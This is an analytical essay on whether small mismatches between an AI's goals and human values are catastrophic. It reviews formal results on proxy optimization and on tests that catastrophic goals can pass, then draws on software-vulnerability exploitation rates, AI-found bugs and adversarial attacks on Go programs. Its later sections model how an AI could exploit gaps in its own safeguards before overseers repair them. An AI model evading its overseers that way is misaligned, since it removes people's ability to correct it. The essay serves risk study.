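A strong optimizer does the most harm when its measure ranks a terrible outcome highest. Yudkowsky has long argued that almost any goal would do this unless it closely copied human values. If he is right, most gaps between an AI's goals and ours are dangerous, and the first premise of the argument from search is very likely true. Mathematicians and philosophers have since turned parts of his claim into theorems.

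### The thesis and its examples

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He expects such a future to be dull, though he would welcome a strange one, such as a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. In one of his examples, a mind has almost every human value except the dislike of boredom, so it replays a single ideal experience until the end of time. In another, a mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what the feelings are about, so it feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends but does neither.

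Each example removes one whole value. Yudkowsky grants that not every such loss would ruin the future, and says only that more than one would. The examples therefore support the claim that *some* small changes to human values have terrible results. His claim about *any* future without those values is much stronger, and he refers readers to about three-quarters of his earlier essays on the same blog for its defense.

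Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a formal argument for the stronger claim. The closest he finds is the extremal version of Goodhart's law. A goal slightly different from ours may rank familiar outcomes as ours does, but an extreme optimizer searches far beyond those outcomes. If the two goals are unrelated there, the outcome that scores highest on the AI's goal should be worth about as much to us as a random arrangement of matter, which is almost nothing.

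Carlsmith says this is not an "airtight argument" that a goal has to be exactly right, because someone still needs to explain when and why the two goals stop agreeing. He also cites Katja Grace, an AI researcher, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different. For example, a mind that never gets bored is very different from one that gets bored a little less easily than we do.

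If the argument held for every small difference in values, it would also apply between people. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who only wants to minimize suffering agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. By the same reasoning, people couldn't trust their own future selves, whose values will have changed a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him has to explain why small differences are less dangerous between people than between people and AIs. Part of his explanation is that people limit one another's power, so nobody has seen what another person would do with unlimited power.

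### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the kind of omission in Yudkowsky's examples. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, and resources are limited. If the AI settles on a final state, it will have pushed every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level, because otherwise it could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources for an attribute its goal includes.

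Their example is a service that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system only the first two as its goal. In a simulation, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Using any other pair as the goal also led to a loss in the end.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can be as large as you like. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can fall below zero, and the available resources allow any combination with

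2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

An AI that maximizes only happiness ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off. But if beauty could fall to −100, the AI would push it that low just to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −96.

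Neth therefore considers the 2021 condition too weak, because by itself it doesn't imply that any harm occurs. He also considers it too strong, because it excludes every measure of value with a lowest level, and optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. One of his replacements requires that some attribute missing from the AI's goal is currently above its minimum, and that every attainable world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, an AI that maximizes its incomplete goal eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. A university department that counts publications is a plausible case, since no number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless.

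Neth's condition makes the harm easy to prove, but it is harder to establish whether the condition holds. Even if it does, the result may be only slightly worse than the present, and the proof doesn't show how long the decline would take. The proof also applies only to goals that leave something out and never change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that overseers who keep revising the goal can achieve steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly. Neth replies that choosing the right revisions would require measuring the things people left out because they were hard to measure. He suggests the simpler rule of stopping whenever things get worse, which works only if people notice the decline and the AI lets them switch it off.

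### A test with a fixed error rate

Developers can also test a goal before they rely on it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask which bad goals could pass such a test. In their model, researchers train an AI and check that its goal is similar enough to human values. An AI that passes then optimizes the world without further correction.

In these theorems, an optimizer is a rule for changing the probabilities of different states of the world. With no optimizing power, the probabilities stay as they were. More power never lowers the average score on the AI's goal, and as power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose scores are as high as possible. One such rule multiplies each state's probability by e^(*k* × score), where *k* is the optimizing power, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

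A goal counts as catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting point, eventually drives average human value to its lowest possible level. This definition is demanding because it excludes goals that lead to disaster under only some optimizers. But "catastrophic" here refers to the worst state in the model, which need not resemble human extinction. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends up at or below a chosen level.

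Their first setting has a finite number of states, which people and the AI each rate from 0 to 1. A goal passes the test if it disagrees with the human ratings on no more than a share β of the states. Suppose people don't rate every state the same and give none of them a perfect 1. A catastrophic goal can then pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1 / (number of states).

The paper illustrates this with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching. If both trains turn, they crash.

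| Switch settings | Human rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI disagrees with people about one state in four, so it passes a test that allows 25% disagreement but fails one that allows 24%. If all four settings are equally likely at first, their average human rating is 0.5. Under the exponential rule above, this average falls to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and to 0.006 at *k* = 50.

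With four states, a limit below 25% allows no disagreement. So under the theorem, a test must rule out every error to exclude every catastrophic goal. That is easy for two switches, but 20 switches have more than a million combinations, and the AI would have to agree with people about all of them.

The result is less severe if people consider some states perfect. Provided that they use at least three different ratings, the threshold becomes

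β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

If people rated the first row of the table 1 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise from 25% to 50%. An AI that also rated that state 1 would rate it as highly as the crash, and some optimizers would choose that state instead. To be catastrophic under *every* optimizer, the AI has to underrate the perfect state as well as overrate the crash. But an AI that only overrated the crash could still crash the trains, so a test result below the new threshold doesn't guarantee safety.

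### The thin spike

In the second setting, the state of the world is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and the point's coordinates could represent the positions of atoms. Ratings change continuously from point to point and reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. A goal passes the test if the probability of a difference larger than α at a randomly sampled point is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal can pass for any positive α and β, however small.

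The proof constructs such a goal. It starts from the human ratings and slightly lowers those near the top, so that none reaches 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at a point people rate 0. A second narrow spike, pointing down to 0, keeps the ratings within the required range. The changes outside the spikes are smaller than α, and the spikes can be made thin enough that the test's samples fall in them with probability below β. The tip of the first spike is now the only state with a value of 1 under the AI's goal, so every optimizer ends up there, even though people give that state the lowest possible rating.

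If the two spikes cover a billionth of the box, a million random tests have about a one in 1,000 chance of hitting either. A blind search would need about a billion tries, but a planner that understood its own goal might go straight to one. The theorem describes what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, and doesn't establish how much power an AI would need to find one.

Cross and colleagues concede that a goal with such a spike isn't particularly natural, and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. But random tests can miss a region that isn't very thin. In a ten-dimensional box, a region a tenth as wide as the box in each direction fills only one ten-billionth of it. If overseers knew which state was worst, they could test it directly, but that would rule out only goals that lead exactly there, not goals that lead to states almost as bad.

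### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

The third setting addresses a possible objection to the 2021 model, that careful developers might not leave any attribute out of the AI's objective. Here the AI's objective increases with every attribute that people want, but may weigh them differently. The set of possible outcomes is bounded, and an outcome is on the frontier if increasing any attribute would require reducing another. The theorem is that such an AI can push human value down to a given level if and only if some outcome on the frontier is that bad for people.

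In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Suppose its budget allows three menus, and the owners value one point of satisfaction as much as 20 meals, while the AI values it as much as one meal.

| Menu | Meals | Satisfaction | Owners' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 40 | 9 | 220 | 49 |
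| Moderate | 70 | 8 | 230 | 78 |
| Cheapest | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The AI serves 100 terrible meals because it values the 30 extra meals more than 8 points of satisfaction. It still values satisfaction, and would improve the food if it could do so without serving fewer meals.

This theorem can also be reassuring, because it gives the exact condition for such a failure. If the worst outcome on the frontier is still acceptable, no weighting of the attributes can lead to anything worse. For example, if a rule that the AI can't evade limited the restaurant to menus with a satisfaction of at least 8, the worst it could do by the owners' measure would be 220. But for a superintelligence, the frontier would include outcomes that no human restaurant or government could bring about, and someone would have to show that all of them are acceptable.

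### From "exists" to "is likely"

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. To get a probability, they would need a prior, a distribution over the goals that training might produce. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so a natural choice is a simplicity prior. This prior gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

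Suppose describing the intended goal takes 100 bits in one programming language and describing a catastrophic goal takes 120. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, the intended goal is about a million times as likely as the catastrophic one. In another language, the catastrophic goal might take 100 bits and the intended one 120, which would reverse the odds. The choice of language can make the probability of any goal arbitrarily large or small, so a useful estimate would require knowing which language real training resembles.

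The pattern of errors can matter more than how common they are. Suppose training gets one of the four railway settings wrong, with equal chances for each, and gives it a random rating between 0 and 1. The AI will prefer a crash only if the error affects the crash setting and raises its rating above 0.9. The chance of that is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. Now suppose a second AI acts in a world with a million states, of which 99.9% are worthless and the best are worth 0.9. If training gives random ratings to 50 of them, the chance that at least one gets more than 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The AI then chooses the state with the highest rating, which is almost certainly worthless. The second AI agrees with people about 99.995% of states, compared with 75% for the first, but it is far more likely to cause the worst result.

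Real errors are unlikely to be as random as in the million-state example. A network that learns that people dislike one train crash will usually infer that they dislike similar ones. Such generalization also separates the theorems from the strongest formal claim about nearly all goals, by Marklund and colleagues. They do assume a distribution, treating the true value of each outcome as an independent random draw, and ask how much information about people's preferences an AI's fixed goal must contain to be safe.

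A description of one safe outcome isn't enough, because the AI may be unable to bring that outcome about. If each outcome is achievable with probability *p*, the designers need to describe about 1/*p* safe ones before they can expect one to work. The number of bits must be at least

(1/*p*) × D(V, ε).

Here V is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and ε is slightly more than the average value an AI would produce by maximizing a goal unrelated to ours. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability ε. With *p* = 1/1,000,000, V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach a figure that would be prohibitive for an AI programmer by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and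 that the designers would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

Their result also depends heavily on the assumption of independent draws, under which learning about one outcome reveals nothing about even a nearly identical one. In a second version, the AI generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to remain enormous, but their argument assumes that the AI can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. If it could usually achieve at least one outcome in a group, the designers would need to describe far fewer groups. Their theorem extends the claim from "some goals" to "almost all goals", but only for values with much less structure than human values seem to have.

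*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from ordinary facts about machine learning. A network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly, its training data are only a sample of what it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best possible settings. Each limitation adds an error that can't be negative, so the total error is zero only if all three are zero. Even a system that met its training objective perfectly would fall short of what people want, because nobody can write that down exactly.

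These are good reasons to think that some error is inevitable, but they are also consistent with a tiny, harmless error. The paper goes further and calls active harm from continued optimization a "plausible default". It argues that the error can grow in the many directions the training objective doesn't constrain, and that nobody can tell in advance whether the error has a heavier tail than the true goal. That uncertainty is a reason to take harm seriously, but it isn't evidence that harm is the usual result. The paper's call for a limit on optimization is easier to defend, because even a modest chance of irreversible harm could justify one. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

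To get from "exists" to "is likely", pessimists would need to estimate how often training produces a catastrophic goal among the AIs that pass their tests:

P(catastrophic | passes) = P(catastrophic) × P(passes | catastrophic) / P(passes).

Cross and colleagues' theorems show that some catastrophic goals would pass, but they give no value for P(catastrophic). If every AI passed, the probability could be one in a million or 99% without contradicting the theorems.

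Experiments could provide a first estimate of the probability. Researchers could choose a target they can calculate exactly, train thousands of systems on incomplete information about it, and keep those that pass a test. They could then optimize hard for what each system had learned and count how often the true score collapsed. The experiments with gold-standard reward models do something similar on a small scale, but they measure how the score changes for a few proxies rather than how often a goal that passes the test turns out to be catastrophic. Pessimists would still have to show that the frequency holds for a superhuman AI, whose options may be unlike anything in the tests, and that such an AI would pursue its goal hard enough to reach the bad outcomes.

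## What software vulnerabilities show about unexploited flaws

Nobody has measured how often training produces a catastrophic goal. But in computer security, the source of Yudkowsky's comparison, several organizations track which flaws attackers use. Attackers ignore most flaws, which is evidence against the claim that any flaw will almost certainly lead to an exploit. However, the published rates measure different things, and a system with many flaws can still be at high risk when the rate per flaw is low.

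### What the records count

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone get around a program's security, so it is a constraint flaw. A *published* vulnerability has an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that had about 260,000 entries at the end of 2024. A *known exploited* vulnerability is one that some organization has evidence attackers have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a prominent list of these, limited to flaws that have a CVE entry, a known remedy and some relevance to government systems or critical infrastructure. Attackers may also have used flaws that aren't on any such list.

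The term *zero-day* has two common meanings. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses it for a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Anthropic uses it for a flaw that the software's developers didn't know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it, so its figure of thousands of zero-days counts flaws rather than attacks.

### How many flaws attackers use

The best-known estimate of how many software vulnerabilities are exploited comes from the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study with FIRST, an association of security response teams. Using several years of attack data, it found that only about 6% of 237,687 published vulnerabilities had ever shown signs of exploitation.

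Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a much lower figure. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation dated from the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE entries published in those six months. The percentage peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, and Garrity's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts it at 1.9% for the first half of 2025.

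This is a ratio between two groups, like a town's deaths this year divided by its births this year. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 55 of the 495 flaws had been public for at least four years before the first evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck promotes its list as more complete than CISA's, so it has a reason to find more exploited flaws.

A government estimate shows how much the age of the flaws matters. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, start from scores that FIRST publishes every day. Each score estimates the chance that someone will observe exploitation of a given flaw within the next 30 days. If a flaw's scores in successive 30-day periods are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, then

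P(exploitation observed so far) ≥ 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ).

One flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress never scored above 16% in 20 periods, but its combined probability of exploitation was 70%. The average combined probability is 1.5% for flaws published since March 2023, 4.7% for those since February 2022, 8.7% for those since April 2021 and 14.6% for the whole CVE list. Older flaws have had more time to attract attackers, but their scores are less reliable, and Mell and Spring don't know the method's margin of error.

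According to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Google's threat researchers report the lowest share of the current year's flaws. The table compares the main figures.

| Source | Evidence of exploitation | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Any activity ever seen | 237,687 published flaws | About 6% |
| Mell and Spring | Estimated from daily scores | 66,125 flaws published since March 2023 | 1.5% |
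| Mell and Spring | Estimated from daily scores | All 273,979 published flaws | 14.6% |
| CISA's list | Confirmed, within CISA's scope | About 260,000 published flaws | 0.5% |
| Garrity | First seen in the first half of 2026, flaws of any age | Flaws published in the same six months | 1.4% |
| Markovic | Seen by Google up to August 2026 | Flaws published in 2026 | 0.23% |

Rates also vary greatly between types of flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates, and 13 of them, or about 2%, were on CISA's list. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) examined 286 flaws that let an attacker stall a program with text that takes it extremely long to process. Of these, 277, or 97%, were on a list combining four sources of evidence.

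Human attackers may not exploit a software flaw even when the method of attack is public. Of the flaws with 2025 identifiers, 26% had sample attack code or exploit details available by the end of that year, but attackers had exploited only about 1% (VulnCheck, 2026).

### Flaws that AI found

Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is close to the overall 1.4%, but 14 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 1,061 vulnerabilities were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) adds that the largest AI bug-hunting programs began only in April and May, so attackers had little time to exploit the flaws those programs found.

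The flaws AI finds are also a skewed sample. Markovic reports that Google's researchers found half of them let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers think this is largely because people direct AI agents at the most sensitive parts of a system. Garrity's 1.3% is some evidence that discovery by an AI doesn't make a flaw unusually attractive to attackers, but it doesn't measure how many flaws attackers would exploit if they had the same AI.

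The largest of these programs is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports 23,019 findings from that scan. In July, Garrity could trace 126 of these to published CVE entries and knew of only one that attackers had exploited, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let outsiders read a site's database.

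A fairer rate is 1 in 126, or 0.8%, although with a single case the true rate could easily be as high as 4%. Dividing by all 23,019 findings gives 0.004%, which is misleading because most of them were the model's own unchecked estimates and outsiders had no way to read about the unpublished ones.

Most of the findings checked so far appear to be real, based on Anthropic's more recent figures. Its public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings for the project by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of them. But a real bug isn't necessarily dangerous. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity looked at findings that had severity ratings in the ledger from both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. In *Anthropic's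 Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier criticized the company for asking people to trust its data without the details.

### One way in is enough

Human attackers have limited time and don't need to exploit every flaw they find. If an attacker finds a hundred flaws in a system and uses one to break in, only 1% of the flaws are exploited, but the system is still compromised. Attackers may not need a software flaw at all. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Others began with, for example, a deceptive phone call or access left over from an earlier break-in.

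If the number of exploits depends on what attackers need, discovering more flaws lowers the share that is exploited without making anyone safer. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell by about a quarter, even though attackers were using more flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that code contains infinitely many vulnerabilities, but that this wouldn't make the number of exploits infinite. If the number of exploits stays fixed while the list of flaws grows without limit, the share that is exploited approaches zero, however much damage attackers do.

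A system's owner needs to know the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of its flaws, which can be calculated in the same way as for repeated tasks. If each of 100 flaws has an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance of at least one being exploited is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or 76%. It passes 95% at 213 flaws. The table below shows how this chance grows with the number of flaws, using three of the rates above as if each were the chance for a single flaw.

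| Rate per flaw | 10 flaws | 100 flaws | 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 2% | 21% | 90% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 6% | 46% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Flaws aren't exploited independently, because attackers concentrate on certain products and vendors. If attackers would exploit either all 100 flaws or none, the chance that at least one is exploited would be only 1.4%. The 76% is also the chance of exploitation somewhere, which is higher than the chance at any particular organization. The Cyentia Institute found that half of all exploited flaws never show up in more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% show up in more than 10%.

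Suppose that 5% of exploited flaws reach 10% of organizations and the rest reach 0.02%. An average exploited flaw then reaches about 0.5% of organizations. For one organization with 100 flaws, the chance of an attack through any of them falls from 76% to about 0.7%. The chance falls this far because attackers have many other targets, so an organization that a capable attacker has singled out can't count on the same protection. The lower figure would also be a poor guide to the behavior of an AI trying to get around its own overseers, because the AI would have a specific target too.

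### What the counts miss

Some exploitation never gets into the records. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on those machines using 61 of the 495 flaws it counted as newly exploited. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Evidence of exploitation also arrives late, so the 0.23% for flaws published in 2026 will probably rise.

FIRST's data can also overstate how many flaws are successfully exploited because, as Mell and Spring point out, it records attempts whether or not they succeed. If attackers keep trying an old exploit on patched machines, the flaw counts as exploited even though the attacks fail. Better detection could therefore raise the number of known attempts without revealing many more successful attacks.

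The bigger difficulty for the AI comparison is that defenders usually learn of a flaw before it appears on the public list. By convention, researchers who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Companies also find many of the flaws in their own software. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that Google's own staff reported most of the vulnerabilities fixed in a recent Chrome update.

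A flaw that only an attacker knows about stays unpublished until someone else discovers it, so published flaws are mostly ones that defenders know about and can patch. An unnoticed gap in an AI's safeguards is more like the unpublished flaw. Whether the AI's overseers could repair it in time is a separate question.

### Attackers are getting faster

In VulnCheck's 2026 count, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. This suggests that attackers are moving faster, but the share of flaws they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number with evidence of exploitation within 31 days was roughly 200, in line with 2024 and 2025. A growing supply of new flaws could also lower the median by giving attackers more recent ones to choose from.

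Mandiant instead measures time to exploitation from the release of a patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, Mandiant estimates −7 days, meaning that the first exploit came an average of a week before the patch.

Mandiant's average can be negative even if attackers exploit most of the flaws after a patch exists, because a few very early attacks can outweigh the later ones. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and three others 10, 20 and 30 days after theirs, the average is −10 days. The figure also covers only exploited flaws, so it leaves out the large majority, which nobody exploited.

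<br>

Google's figures are more concerning because they show more attacks, not just faster ones. Its researchers recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 3 a month to about 7.

The researchers suspect that AI helps attackers exploit patched flaws. Comparing a program's code before and after a patch can reveal the flaw, which attackers can then exploit on machines that still run the old version. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined within a week. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also describes the first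 attacker Google had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

### Bugs that survived for decades

Attackers can exploit only the flaws they find, and some stay hidden for a long time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several that the model found for Anthropic. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

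The bug was in the code OpenBSD uses to keep a list of gaps in the data another computer has received. When a message reports that more data has arrived, OpenBSD checks where the reported range ends but not where it starts. This is usually harmless, but if one message both removes the only gap on the list and causes OpenBSD to add another, OpenBSD tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes.

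For this to happen, the start of the range has to test as both below one number and above a larger one. This is possible because OpenBSD compares positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, which can represent only a limited range. If an attacker puts the start about two billion positions away, both subtractions overflow and both tests wrongly pass. An attacker could use this to crash machines over a network repeatedly.

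Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and the runs also found several dozen other problems. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Another bug had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. FFmpeg numbers the sections, or slices, of each video frame, and uses 65,535 to mark any part of the frame that doesn't belong to a slice yet. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame. In a specially made frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets the number 65,535, so the program treats an empty position as part of that slice. It then writes data outside the memory it should be using.

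Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated videos without finding this flaw. It is a real example of what Yudkowsky imagined, a program with very rare bad inputs. It also shows why a long safe record is weak evidence that a better searcher will find nothing. The model found the OpenBSD bug within weeks, though nobody had reported it in 27 years. From that record alone, Laplace's rule of succession would have put the chance of discovery in the next year at (0 + 1)/(27 + 2), or about 3%.

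The OpenBSD bug crashes a machine but doesn't give an attacker control of it, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a working attack from the FFmpeg bug. Exploiting a flaw is a separate ability from finding one, and Mythos Preview is also much better at it than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment.

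### What carries over to AI

The Firefox experiment matches the argument from search more closely than any of the annual rates do, because the flaws stayed the same and only the searcher changed. The weaker model's rate would have been a very poor forecast of the stronger model's. The historical rates have the same limitation, since they reflect the work of people with limited time and skill, and a superhuman AI might have far more of both.

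In another test, a much stronger model still failed against nearly all its targets. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It gained full control of ten programs, compared with none for Opus 4.6. With more runs, it might have gained control of more.

The model was also searching because people had told it to. Everyone who attacked a system in the software records already had a reason to, so we can't use those records to estimate how often an AI would want to get past its safeguards. They are evidence about constraint flaws, but they don't show how often training produces goal flaws. We also can't use them to estimate how many exploitable gaps an AI's safeguards have, because nobody keeps a list of those gaps like the CVE list.

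A model that is better at exploiting weaknesses can be much more likely to get past the same safeguards. Suppose an AI's safeguards have 20 independent weaknesses, and exploiting any one is enough to get past them. A weak model with a 0.1% chance of exploiting each weakness would succeed about 2% of the time. A stronger model with a 10% chance for each would succeed about 88% of the time, even though it would fail to exploit most of the weaknesses.

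## Are flaws corrected before they are exploited?

A stronger model can exploit 20 weaknesses only if they are still there. Overseers also look for flaws and repair many of those they find. The outcome therefore depends on whether they repair a dangerous flaw before the AI becomes capable enough to exploit it.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose each generation of AI models has some chance of exploiting a dangerous flaw before its overseers repair it, if no earlier generation has done so. These chances combine over the generations just as a software flaw's scores did over successive 30-day periods. The total depends heavily on whether the risk falls from one generation to the next:

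| Risk in each generation | Total after 5 | Total after 20 | Total for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 41% | 88% | 100% |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on | 21% | 31% | 100% |
| 1%, then twice as much each time, up to 100% | 28% | 100% | 100% |

If the risk halves each generation, the later risks add little to the total. In the third row, the risk falls more slowly and the total approaches 100%, but it takes about five trillion generations to pass 95%. So even if failure is certain "eventually", we may not be able to infer much from that about the next century.

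The last row is closest to what MIRI's researchers fear, because early models are too weak to do much harm. It also shows why a short safe record is poor evidence of safety. Three generations would pass without a failure 93% of the time in that row, compared with 83% in the row where the risk halves, so someone unsure which of the two is right should become slightly more worried after three safe generations.

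A constant risk of 10% per generation also assumes that people learn nothing from surviving. If there were a 50% chance that today's methods had a 20% risk of failing in each generation, and a 50% chance that they never failed, the first generation's risk would still be 10%, but the total risk could never exceed 50%.

For a single flaw, the race depends on relative speed. If the overseers have a small daily chance *a* of finding it and the AI has a small daily chance *b*, the AI finds it first with probability

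*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If overseers correct flaws nine times as fast as the AI finds and exploits them, the AI exploits a flaw before it is corrected 10% of the time. To cut that to 5%, overseers would have to be 19 times as fast. Faster repairs therefore don't reduce the risk if the AI gets faster at finding flaws by the same factor.

### Repairs that failed in Go

Researchers have studied several rounds of attack and repair in the board game Go. The strongest publicly available program, KataGo, was far better than any human player, and ordinary play had not revealed a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacking programs won more than 97% of their games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, but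 they lost to human amateurs.

The best-known trick against KataGo exploits its poor judgment of groups of stones that form a closed ring. Human experts learned the trick and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs with it. KataGo's developers trained it on such attacks, but the weakness persisted.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

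This is good evidence that repairs can be too narrow. Unlike the overseers of a general-purpose AI, the defenders knew what kind of flaw they were looking for and worked in a game with fixed rules, where a program can practice as much as needed.

But the attackers had an advantage that an AI trying to evade its monitors might lack: they could play an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked, with no penalty for losing. An AI that needed thousands of failed attempts to learn to get past a monitor would probably alert its overseers long before it succeeded. The overseers can also attack their own safeguards first. The 2022 study did this for KataGo and found the weakness using a fraction of the compute needed to train the program.

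### How quickly the models improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate of growth, a safeguard that takes a year to develop has to work on a model with about ten times the time horizon of the one its designers started with.

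Time horizons measure useful work, so they are only indirect evidence of an ability to exploit flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that the company's model Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

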